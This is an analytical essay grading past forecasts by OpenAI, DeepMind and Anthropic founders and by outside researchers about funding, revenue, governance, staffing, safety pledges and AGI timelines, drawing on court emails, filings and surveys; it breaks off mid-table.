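In his reply of 30 December, included in the fuller thread from Internal Tech Emails, Altman wrote that he believed OpenAI had "a credible path to get sufficient capital". This came true within seven months, if "sufficient" means enough for the next stage. Microsoft invested a further $2 billion in 2021 and agreed in January 2023 to invest about $10 billion more.

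Musk answered that OpenAI was not a serious counterweight to DeepMind and Google and "will only get further behind". He did not repeat the condition he had stated five days before, though he probably still had it in mind. As written, the prediction was wrong. The work did eventually cost billions a year, as he expected, but OpenAI did not have to start spending at that rate in 2019 to have a chance.

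Microsoft could invest in OpenAI without sharing its beliefs about AGI. At the trial, lawyers produced emails in which Microsoft executives worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon's cloud business. Big Technology quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". He also complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft like an interchangeable supplier of GPUs. Neither Musk nor Karpathy had considered that rivalry between cloud companies would bring in money, apart from Karpathy's remark about company culture.

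### What DeepMind cost

DeepMind had raised more than $50 million and employed at least 50 people when Google bought it in January 2014, according to Silicon UK's *UK AI firm DeepMind bought by Google*. Google did not disclose the price. *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014) put the reported price at $400 million to $500 million, and CFO magazine later put it at around $600 million.

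By 2018, running DeepMind for a year cost Google more than any of these prices. In its accounts for 2019, DeepMind reported expenses of £568 million in 2018 and £717 million in 2019, or about $760 million and $915 million at the exchange rates then. It lost £477 million in 2019. Another Google company also waived £1.1 billion in loans and interest that DeepMind owed.

These accounts also roughly support Karpathy's guess of $500 million a year. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* gives DeepMind's 2017 loss as £302.2 million and its revenue as £54.4 million, which implies costs of about £357 million, or $460 million. Karpathy had excluded compute and the accounts probably include some of it, so the match may be partly luck, but he understood the financial challenge OpenAI faced.

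DeepMind (2021) reported a profit of £44 million for 2020, after years of large losses. DeepMind earned its revenue by providing research to other Alphabet companies, so the profit depended on how much Alphabet chose to pay its own subsidiary, not on a commercial breakthrough.

Legg did not forecast any of these sums in writing in 2009, but he correctly predicted that AGI projects would be better funded, particularly from 2015. Google bought DeepMind shortly before then, and OpenAI announced its $1 billion in December 2015. Legg had also proposed a parent organisation that would run a contest between teams, because he thought betting on a single approach would almost certainly fail. Google came closest to being that organisation. It paid for both DeepMind and Google Brain for nine years and bought a stake in Anthropic, but it never ran such a contest and eventually merged its two laboratories.

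### Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a leaked presentation that Anthropic had prepared for investors. Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned a model called Claude-Next that would be ten times as capable as the strongest AI at the time, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over the next 18 months. It estimated that training the model would take about 10²⁵ operations on tens of thousands of GPUs.

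The fundraising goal was too low. Amazon had invested $4 billion by March 2024. Together with a $450 million round in May 2023 and Google's first payments, this took Anthropic past $5 billion after about a year, for a ratio of roughly 0.5. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it.

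The forecast about the model is harder to judge, because "ten times as capable" has no agreed unit and Anthropic never released a model under the planned name. Anthropic probably met the compute target on time, since outside estimates put Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, at somewhat more than 10²⁵ operations. But the target was less ambitious than TechCrunch's report suggested. The report put it several orders of magnitude above the largest models then available, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about twice the planned amount.

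In its boldest claim, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch later. This gave investors an obvious reason to invest immediately. Karpathy and Musk had made a similar forecast about Google, but Anthropic was itself a young company trying to catch an established leader.

So far, the leading lab has kept changing. On LMArena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers from different models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. Business usage also shifted. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reports that OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 32%. Anthropic then lost ground in the summer of 2026. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked several of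 its Opus models and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

This evidence makes the claim look unlikely but doesn't refute it yet, because Anthropic was talking about what would happen after the models of 2026. A company that could not be caught in 2027 would need a much larger lead than anyone held in 2025 or 2026. Newcomers with enough money could also still catch up with the leaders. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within two years it had trained Grok 3, one of the largest models of its time. A weaker version of the claim may still come true, in which a few very rich companies keep passing one another and nobody else can afford to join them.

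Anthropic has not given up the idea of a permanent lead. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's main plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. That would be a stronger reason to expect a permanent lead than having the best model in a given year, but it is another forecast that Anthropic is making to investors.

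### Revenue so far

AI companies often describe their sales with an annualised figure, or run rate, which extends revenue from a short period, such as a month, to a full year. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* warns that this is not the same as reported annual revenue and that OpenAI and Anthropic may calculate it differently.

The warning was justified within weeks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) repeated a 29 September report that OpenAI's run rate had almost reached $70 billion, after growing 70% since the start of the third quarter. The real figure was about $50 billion. According to Business Today, investors had got the higher figure by applying OpenAI's 70% growth to an August estimate of $40 billion, which was calculated with Anthropic's method. If the $50 billion and 70%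 figures are both right, OpenAI's run rate was about $29 billion at the start of July.

| Company and period | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Full year, from the prospectus, which must normally include audited annual accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | From the prospectus; half-year figures are normally unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Preliminary and unaudited |
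| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | $65 billion a year | Run rate, unaudited |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | About $50 billion a year | Run rate, unaudited, from press reports |

Anthropic's forecast for 2026 was far too low. In late 2025 it expected its run rate to double or nearly triple, to around $26 billion. The run rate passed $47 billion by May and reached $65 billion by the end of July. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter growth at 45%, which implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first. Anthropic therefore had slightly more revenue in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025.

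Anthropic may have underestimated its profits as well. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported that the company was on course to break even in two years. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue, but most of the loss comes from financing that investors can convert into shares. For example, if a company's value rises from $300 billion to $965 billion, notes that convert into 1% of it rise in value from $3 billion to $9.65 billion. The company must record the $6.65 billion increase as a loss, even though it has paid no money.

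The same effect explains most of the loss for 2025. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts that loss at nearly $42 billion, of which about $34 billion was this kind of accounting charge. The other $8 billion arose because Anthropic spent $12.65 billion and earned $4.6 billion. In the first half of 2026, by Mowshowitz's reading, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent, which means it broke even on a cash basis over a year earlier than forecast. But the surplus may not last, because nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers and many large clients had no long-term contract.

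OpenAI's longest-range revenue forecast cannot yet be judged. In June 2025, when its annualised revenue had just reached $10 billion, the company was aiming for $125 billion by 2029, according to *TechCrunch*, a Greek summary of American reports on Liberal.gr. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion in September 2026, more than double the level nine months earlier, and would have to grow by about a third each year to reach $125 billion by the end of 2029.

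## Ownership, control, staffing and safety promises

OpenAI's failed funding forecasts also upset its plans for ownership and control, because whoever paid for its computers could bargain over who ran the laboratory. The founders drew up the first plan before hiring anyone, and OpenAI replaced its structure in 2019 and again in 2025. DeepMind's founders sold their company and then spent years trying to regain some independence.

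### OpenAI's plans for itself

In a June 2015 email to Musk, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. When it was unclear how to use the technology "for the good of the world", these five would decide. Altman wrote that the head of the research team probably should not be one of them. He also wanted to give researchers shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that they could get rich without a financial stake in what they built.

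Almost none of this lasted. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz never joined the board. Altman became chief executive in 2019 and kept his board seat, and from that year OpenAI's staff received a share of its own profits. In November 2015 Altman had also planned bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Helen Toner, a director from 2021 to 2023, later said that the board learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. ChatGPT may not have been dangerous enough for such a rule to apply, but the directors had no chance to decide that before its release.

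Musk told Altman in November 2015 that he would prefer "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company with shareholders alongside a charity. OpenAI now has a similar structure. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) describes a nonprofit that controls a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit's shares in the corporation were worth about $130 billion. Musk came closer to this structure than anyone else did in 2015, but for a different reason. He thought that mixing Y Combinator shares with a nonprofit salary would muddle staff incentives, and he did not mention the cost of computers.

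By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all doubted that a nonprofit was still the right form. On 21 July Brockman sent Musk a sequence of three stages:

- a research nonprofit until the end of 2017;
- a for-profit company doing AI research and hardware, starting in 2018;
- a government project, with two question marks instead of a date.

OpenAI announced its for-profit company on 11 March 2019. If "starting 2018" allowed any date in that year, the company was ten weeks late, which gives a ratio of 1.1. The company had no hardware business, so Brockman was right about only half of the second stage. No government has taken over OpenAI, but the third stage had no date, so that prediction cannot be called wrong yet.

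The merger with Cerebras did not happen either. By September 2017 the founders expected Tesla to make any purchase of Cerebras, which worried Sutskever and Brockman because Tesla has a duty to its shareholders, not to OpenAI's mission.

The larger negotiation, over a new company with Musk, collapsed in September 2017. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own 50–60% of the shares and initially control the board. He predicted that his control would "change quickly" as other investors joined, until he had about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16. Sutskever and Brockman did not believe this and wrote that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk ended the talks within minutes. His prediction can't be checked because he never gained control.

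Musk then proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, with an initial budget of $1 billion. According to OpenAI, its staff did not want to work there. When Musk left in February 2018, he said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, which he believed was the only organisation that could raise enough money. He later pursued it at xAI instead, which is now part of SpaceX.

Brockman's private notes suggest that he was less committed to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit than his emails implied. On 6 November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" (a public benefit corporation). They ranked a well-funded nonprofit second and quitting third. In January 2018 he emailed Musk that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit". OpenAI says in the founders' defense that they had told Musk about their preference and were willing to continue as a nonprofit if it could raise enough money. That may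 be true, but someone who read only the January email would have misjudged what Brockman wanted.

The same notes contain perhaps the best organisational forecast in the OpenAI record. Brockman wrote that he could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". Musk sued in 2024. Brockman had also predicted Musk's complaint that the founders had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him.

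### The capped-profit company and its replacement

The 2019 company was a compromise between a charity and an ordinary start-up. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they had put in:

payout = the smaller of (value of the investor's share) and (100 × amount invested).

Someone who invested $10 million could make up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became enormously successful, so they could accept it. In a 2022 message, Altman defended the cap as the only way he had found to raise the capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". He added that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

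The cap lasted until October 2025. OpenAI then gave its investors and staff ordinary shares, with about 27% going to Microsoft and 26% to the nonprofit, which it renamed the OpenAI Foundation. In May 2025 Altman had told staff that a cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when many strong companies were competing. This reasonably explains why the founders' expectations changed, but it is less convincing as a reason to remove the cap, which would not have affected investors unless the company was enormously successful.

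In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure that would have left its nonprofit with shares in the company but no control over it. OpenAI withdrew that part of the proposal after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk asked the court for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. A nine-person jury in Oakland, California, rejected his claims on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

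The jurors found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He argued that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, and OpenAI answered that he should have known much earlier. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal analysis that cites the court documents, explains that under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they had decided that a claim was late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments.

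The verdict does not settle whether the 2015 plan was a promise or only an intention. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, OpenAI's lawyers denied that any binding agreement required it to stay purely nonprofit and said it had to change because advanced AI costs billions. The emails partly support both sides. The founders publicly chose a nonprofit and used that choice to attract researchers, but Musk suggested a company before OpenAI opened and registered one himself in September 2017.

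Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal. A party in an American federal court usually has to wait until the judge has dealt with the whole case, so his lawyers asked for an immediate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq, writing after 10 August, found that the judge had not granted one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. (xAI has gone to the appeals court in a different case, about trade secrets.)

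Other parts of the Oakland case remain open. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI's arrangements with Microsoft restrict competition, and OpenAI has countersued them. The judge doubted that the competition claims could succeed in such a competitive industry, and in July she appointed a mediator. A separate competition case by Musk's companies goes to trial in Texas in March 2027.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

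When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, they required that Google set up an ethics board and that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Hodson reported in 2019 that a written agreement also gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. *Book review* discusses *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of Hassabis and DeepMind. According to the review, Suleyman pressed Google for an ethics and safety board harder than DeepMind's other leaders did, but he lacked the political skills to get his way.

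The board achieved very little. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk describes one meeting, at SpaceX in 2015, which convinced Musk that the board was worthless. He helped found OpenAI later that year. Google never published a list of members. The agreement about AGI has not taken effect because DeepMind, by its own account, has not built AGI, but no working board exists to take control if it does.

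The founders also tried to change DeepMind's legal form. They thought a single corporation should not control powerful AI, so they negotiated for several years over a structure without ordinary shareholders, like those British charities use. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, seven years after the sale. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain.

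The merger made DeepMind less independent but gave Hassabis more influence, since he now ran almost all of Google's AI research. Google DeepMind presents the merger as a way to combine talented researchers with Google's computers. Mallaby says DeepMind ended its gradual approach because ChatGPT became popular. Hassabis told him "This is wartime" five months after ChatGPT's success.

In February 2025, Google also dropped the promise in its 2018 AI principles not to develop AI for weapons, so the condition about weapons no longer held as a general policy. Hassabis co-wrote the post defending the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to protect national security.

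### Why control moved to the people with money

The founders knew that their costs would rise steeply, but they did not work out how this would affect control of the laboratory. If spending triples each year, which is roughly right for OpenAI's hardware, the laboratory must raise more than twice as much each year as it has spent in all previous years combined. Influence soon shifts from past donors to potential funders.

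Musk had this kind of power in 2017. Brockman's notes record Musk saying that he had provided 70% of OpenAI's cash. When the talks collapsed, Musk threatened to stop paying. Two years later, Microsoft's first investment was larger than all the donations OpenAI had received. The 2015 plan had assumed that people with no financial stake would govern the laboratory and could raise its running costs from donors. When donations could no longer cover those costs, OpenAI had to give investors and staff a financial stake, which gave them an interest in how the board used its powers.

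In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. The board had the legal right to do so, and Microsoft had no seat on it. But Microsoft offered jobs to any employee who wanted to leave, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to go. Many also stood to make money from a share sale that the crisis put at risk. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

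In 2017 Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that a company close to AGI would matter much more than any individual. Sutskever's view proved wrong in 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together over Altman's dismissal and that threat secured his return. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman but then signed the staff's letter asking for him back. His 2017 view holds up better when one person leaves alone, since OpenAI carried on without much trouble after Sutskever left in 2024.

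Factors other than money also affected who controlled the labs. Musk was the richest person in the 2017 talks, but Sutskever and Brockman would not accept his terms. In 2025 the attorneys general kept the nonprofit in formal control of OpenAI, although OpenAI's investors would have preferred a simpler company. Google's control of DeepMind came from owning it outright since 2014, though rising costs made it harder for DeepMind to leave. All of the plans were less accurate than Sutskever and Brockman's admission in September 2017 that they did not know how decisions about structure would turn out over "the next month, year, or five years".

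### Staff numbers

Sutskever and Brockman each gave Musk a hiring plan, about six months apart. Sutskever said in July 2017 that OpenAI was limited by the number of smart people trying out ideas.

| Date | Sutskever, July 2017 | Brockman, January 2018 | Actual staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2019 | 120 | 100 | About 100 in March 2019 |
| Around January 2020 | 200 | 300 | About 120 |
| End of 2020 | – | 900 | Far fewer; 375 in January 2023 |

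Brockman's headcount forecast for the first year, made only 11 months ahead, was almost exactly right. After that, both he and Sutskever predicted too many employees. OpenAI reached 60% of Sutskever's target for January 2020 and 40% of Brockman's. It passed a headcount of 900 in about early 2024, roughly six years after Brockman's forecast, for a lateness ratio of about 2.1.

Sutskever predicted staff growth more accurately than Brockman. Sutskever expected the staff to grow by a half to two-thirds each year, while Brockman expected it to triple. It grew from about 100 in March 2019 to about 770 in November 2023, or by about half each year.

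Brockman's plan depended on money that OpenAI did not have. At the $300,000 a year it was offering recruits in 2016, a staff of 900 would have cost $270 million a year, about twice all the donations it ever received. He had said that OpenAI was ready to grow massively "given the resources", so the shortfall is weak evidence of whether he could have hired and managed so many people. But he may not have needed that many, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 with a small fraction of the planned staff and spent much of the money it raised in those years on computing.

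### Openness

On 2 January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI opened, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents wrote to Musk that sharing AI openly might increase the danger, and recommended "Should AI Be Open?", an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex. Sutskever told his colleagues that the essay argued that if AI can improve itself very quickly, and a safe version is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build the unsafe version.

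He answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right policy in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to his message.

Sutskever's forecast came true. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, released it that November, and then offered GPT-3 only as a paid service. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told *The Verge* that year that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much, although in 2016 he had called sharing the right strategy for the time being.

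But Sutskever was the chief scientist, and his colleagues agreed with him. He was describing a policy he could help carry out, so its success is evidence of his intentions and influence more than of his foresight. His reasoning did involve some prediction, because he had to expect that models would become powerful enough for secrecy to seem worthwhile. He did not mention commercial competition, which turned out to be an important motive for secrecy.

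OpenAI's public announcement in December 2015 gave a simpler version, saying that the lab would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In March 2016, a fact checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman told Musk he would answer that this was best in the short term, but that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology. The charter published in April 2018 also warned that safety and security concerns would reduce publication. Its readers could have predicted the later secrecy, which would have surprised anyone who relied on the original announcement.

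In August 2025, after Sutskever had left, OpenAI went against the trend by releasing two language models that anyone could download and run. They were less capable than its best models, so the release fits his rule fairly well.

### Promises to solve safety

Brockman wrote in his January 2018 plan that OpenAI believed it was "uniquely" on course to solve the safety problem, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, or by January 2021. The claim was wrong, since OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that it had no way to control a potentially superintelligent AI. By late 2026 the claim's lateness ratio was above 2.9.

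OpenAI had made some progress. In 2017, its researchers and DeepMind's had published a method for training on human preferences, which later made language models less likely to give harmful answers. But the method depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, which gets harder as systems become more capable than the people judging them. It could be called a solution in broad strokes for the chatbots of 2022, but Brockman was writing about AGI.

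### The promise to help a rival

In the same email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". OpenAI turned this into a commitment in its charter three months later. It would stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

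OpenAI has not announced that any rival has met this condition. The wording leaves OpenAI free to decide whether another project shares its values. Its founders doubted that their main competitor shared them. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship".

The trigger also works badly when there are several leading laboratories. Suppose three rivals are equally likely to succeed, with a 90% chance that one of them will build AGI first within two years. Each has only a 30% chance, so OpenAI would not have to help any of them. The clause was better suited to 2018, when OpenAI was worried mainly about DeepMind. Legg's late-2026 estimate of a 65% chance of AGI by 2028 covers only slightly more than two years, but it would not trigger the clause either, because it includes AGI from any developer.

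OpenAI's board did once propose merging with a rival, though for a different reason. After dismissing Altman in November 2023, it asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined. According to *Book review*, OpenAI had rushed to release ChatGPT a year earlier because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product.

### Superalignment

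OpenAI set its next safety deadline in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, which planned to build an automated safety researcher about as capable as a person and then run it at very large scale. To check the system, the team would use AI to help people evaluate difficult work, search models for hidden problems, and train some models to behave badly to see whether its tests caught them.

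OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. That amount was fixed, while OpenAI's total compute was growing quickly. At fourfold growth a year, it would be 5% of the total in 2024 and a little over 1% in 2025. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024, citing several people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share.

Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team about ten months into its planned four years. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said that it was integrating the work more deeply across its research, and Altman agreed that the company had more to do. The technical goal could still be met by its July 2027 deadline, but the organisational plan has failed, because the team, its leaders and its reserved compute were all supposed to stay in place until the work was done.

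### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not enough for the models' dangerous abilities. In principle, this is easier to keep than a promise to solve safety by a deadline, because a company can always stop its own work. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not necessarily pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

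Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had several well-funded rivals. The original policy allowed for much looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. By 2026, Anthropic treated ordinary competition between companies as enough reason to loosen its limits.

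Money could have influenced Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge even if investors did not demand it. Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors had depended on staying among the leaders, so a long pause would have threatened the business they were funding. Anthropic had given a separate trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, the power to elect most of its board in order to protect its mission from commercial pressure. This arrangement did not keep the pledge in place.

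## Whether people inside the laboratories forecast better than outsiders

OpenAI's early forecasts were mostly too optimistic, but outsiders might have done even worse. A fair comparison needs forecasts from insiders and outsiders on similar questions, made at about the same time, and few exist. Laboratory staff see unreleased models and know how much computing power their company has ordered. Outsiders know less, but they usually have less to gain from a confident forecast.

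### Dates for human-level AI up to 2012

Armstrong and Sotala examined whether experts predicted AI better than other people. They used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author gave a range. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years.

Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a date 20 years away sounds exciting but is unlikely to embarrass its author before retirement. Another theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, did not fit the data. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the author's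 expected lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that they had reached this conclusion by misreading a spreadsheet column, which recorded how someone arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala accepted the correction but pointed out that experts still disagreed widely and that many of their past predictions had failed.

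Grace's group had already made its own version of the database. It removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions, and sorted the authors by field. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median date of 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers who made predictions after 2000, and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. Six futurists, who study or write about the long-term future, had a median of about 2030. Six people who fitted none of these descriptions had a median of 2101.

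People working on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, though no sooner than futurists did. They may have known more than their colleagues, but AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* notes that a field will be too optimistic if only the people most optimistic about it enter, even if none of them is biased. AI Impacts also found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, so a founder's blog post and an anonymous survey answer are hard to compare directly.

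### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reduce this problem because researchers answer privately and don't choose the subject. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, as *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) describes. They repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian press report, covers the December 2024 round, which Grace's team published only in September 2026. A different team ran a similar survey in 2019, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes.

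| Survey | Researchers | Even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060, for over 90% of economically relevant tasks | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecasts in the 2024 survey come mostly from outsiders. According to its report, the survey probably under-represented staff at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences where participants were recruited. Only about 10% of those invited replied.

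The researchers' dates have moved towards those of the insiders. In 2016 they expected to wait 45 years for machines that could do every task. In 2024 they expected to wait 18 years, rather than the 37 that would have remained if they had kept to their original date. Legg had given even odds of AGI by 2028 throughout. The shift suggests that he was right to expect faster progress than most of his colleagues did, but it doesn't confirm his date. Researchers also hear what laboratory leaders say, so some of the shift could be imitation.

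Zhang and colleagues found weak evidence that outsiders were slow to notice the change. When they questioned 49 of the 2016 participants again in 2019 and early 2020, the group's forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the shift could easily be chance. OpenAI published its scaling equations in January 2020 and GPT-3 a few months later, so some of its staff were becoming more confident while these researchers' forecasts were, if anything, moving later.

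The answers also depend heavily on wording, so most participants probably had no settled view of the date. In 2023 half the participants named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of success, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, which implied a wait of 34 years. This difference is larger than the 13-year fall in the forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Asking about occupations instead of tasks added 69 years, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

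Their forecasts for narrower tasks are easier to check. Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded the 2016 survey's predictions for 32 milestones. He judged that AI had reached ten by February 2023, when the surveyed researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if all their predicted timelines had been 1.5 times longer or shorter.

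That score is less impressive than it looks. Someone who gave each milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored

0.31 × (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.21.

Nobody knew that share in advance, so the researchers deserve credit for getting the overall pace right. They were worse at predicting which tasks AI would master. Levermore found that AI progressed faster than they expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics. He also rounded probabilities down, which counted slightly against them.

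In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander graded the same survey and was amazed by its accuracy. The researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. But he found that participants in the 2022 survey had done very badly, with nine milestones arriving before their median date and none after it. They expected a computer to play poker well enough to win the World Series by 2027, although one had already beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT, which appeared three months after the 2022 survey closed, reached five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away.

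Alexander suspected that many participants had no particular year in mind and named a wait that sounded reasonable. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would not have moved if the researchers had kept to their forecasts, and would have moved six years later if they had always named about the same wait.

The errors in mathematics forecasts have grown since then. The 2016 researchers gave even odds that AI would match the best contestants in the Putnam, a very hard American university competition, by 2051. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. The model used far more computing than a contestant could, but the forecast was still about 25 years too late.

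Researchers disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 of them, and 22.3% said it had, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). More than half thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small and informal to represent the field, but the disagreement shows why nobody can yet judge the accuracy of long-range forecasts of AGI's arrival.

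### Superforecasters and expert panels

Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events unusually well in forecasting tournaments. They have good habits, such as starting from how often similar things have happened, but these may mislead them when progress suddenly speeds up.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of school competition problems. They expected the best score in June 2022 to be 12.7%, but a Google model reached 50.3%.

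The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, provides the closest comparison between different kinds of forecaster. In 2021 and 2022, several people estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute put the question to superforecasters and specialists in its 2022 tournament. Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had never worked at an AI company, made almost the same forecast in a public argument. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

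| Forecaster | Chance of gold by the end of 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Over 16% | Below 0.71 |
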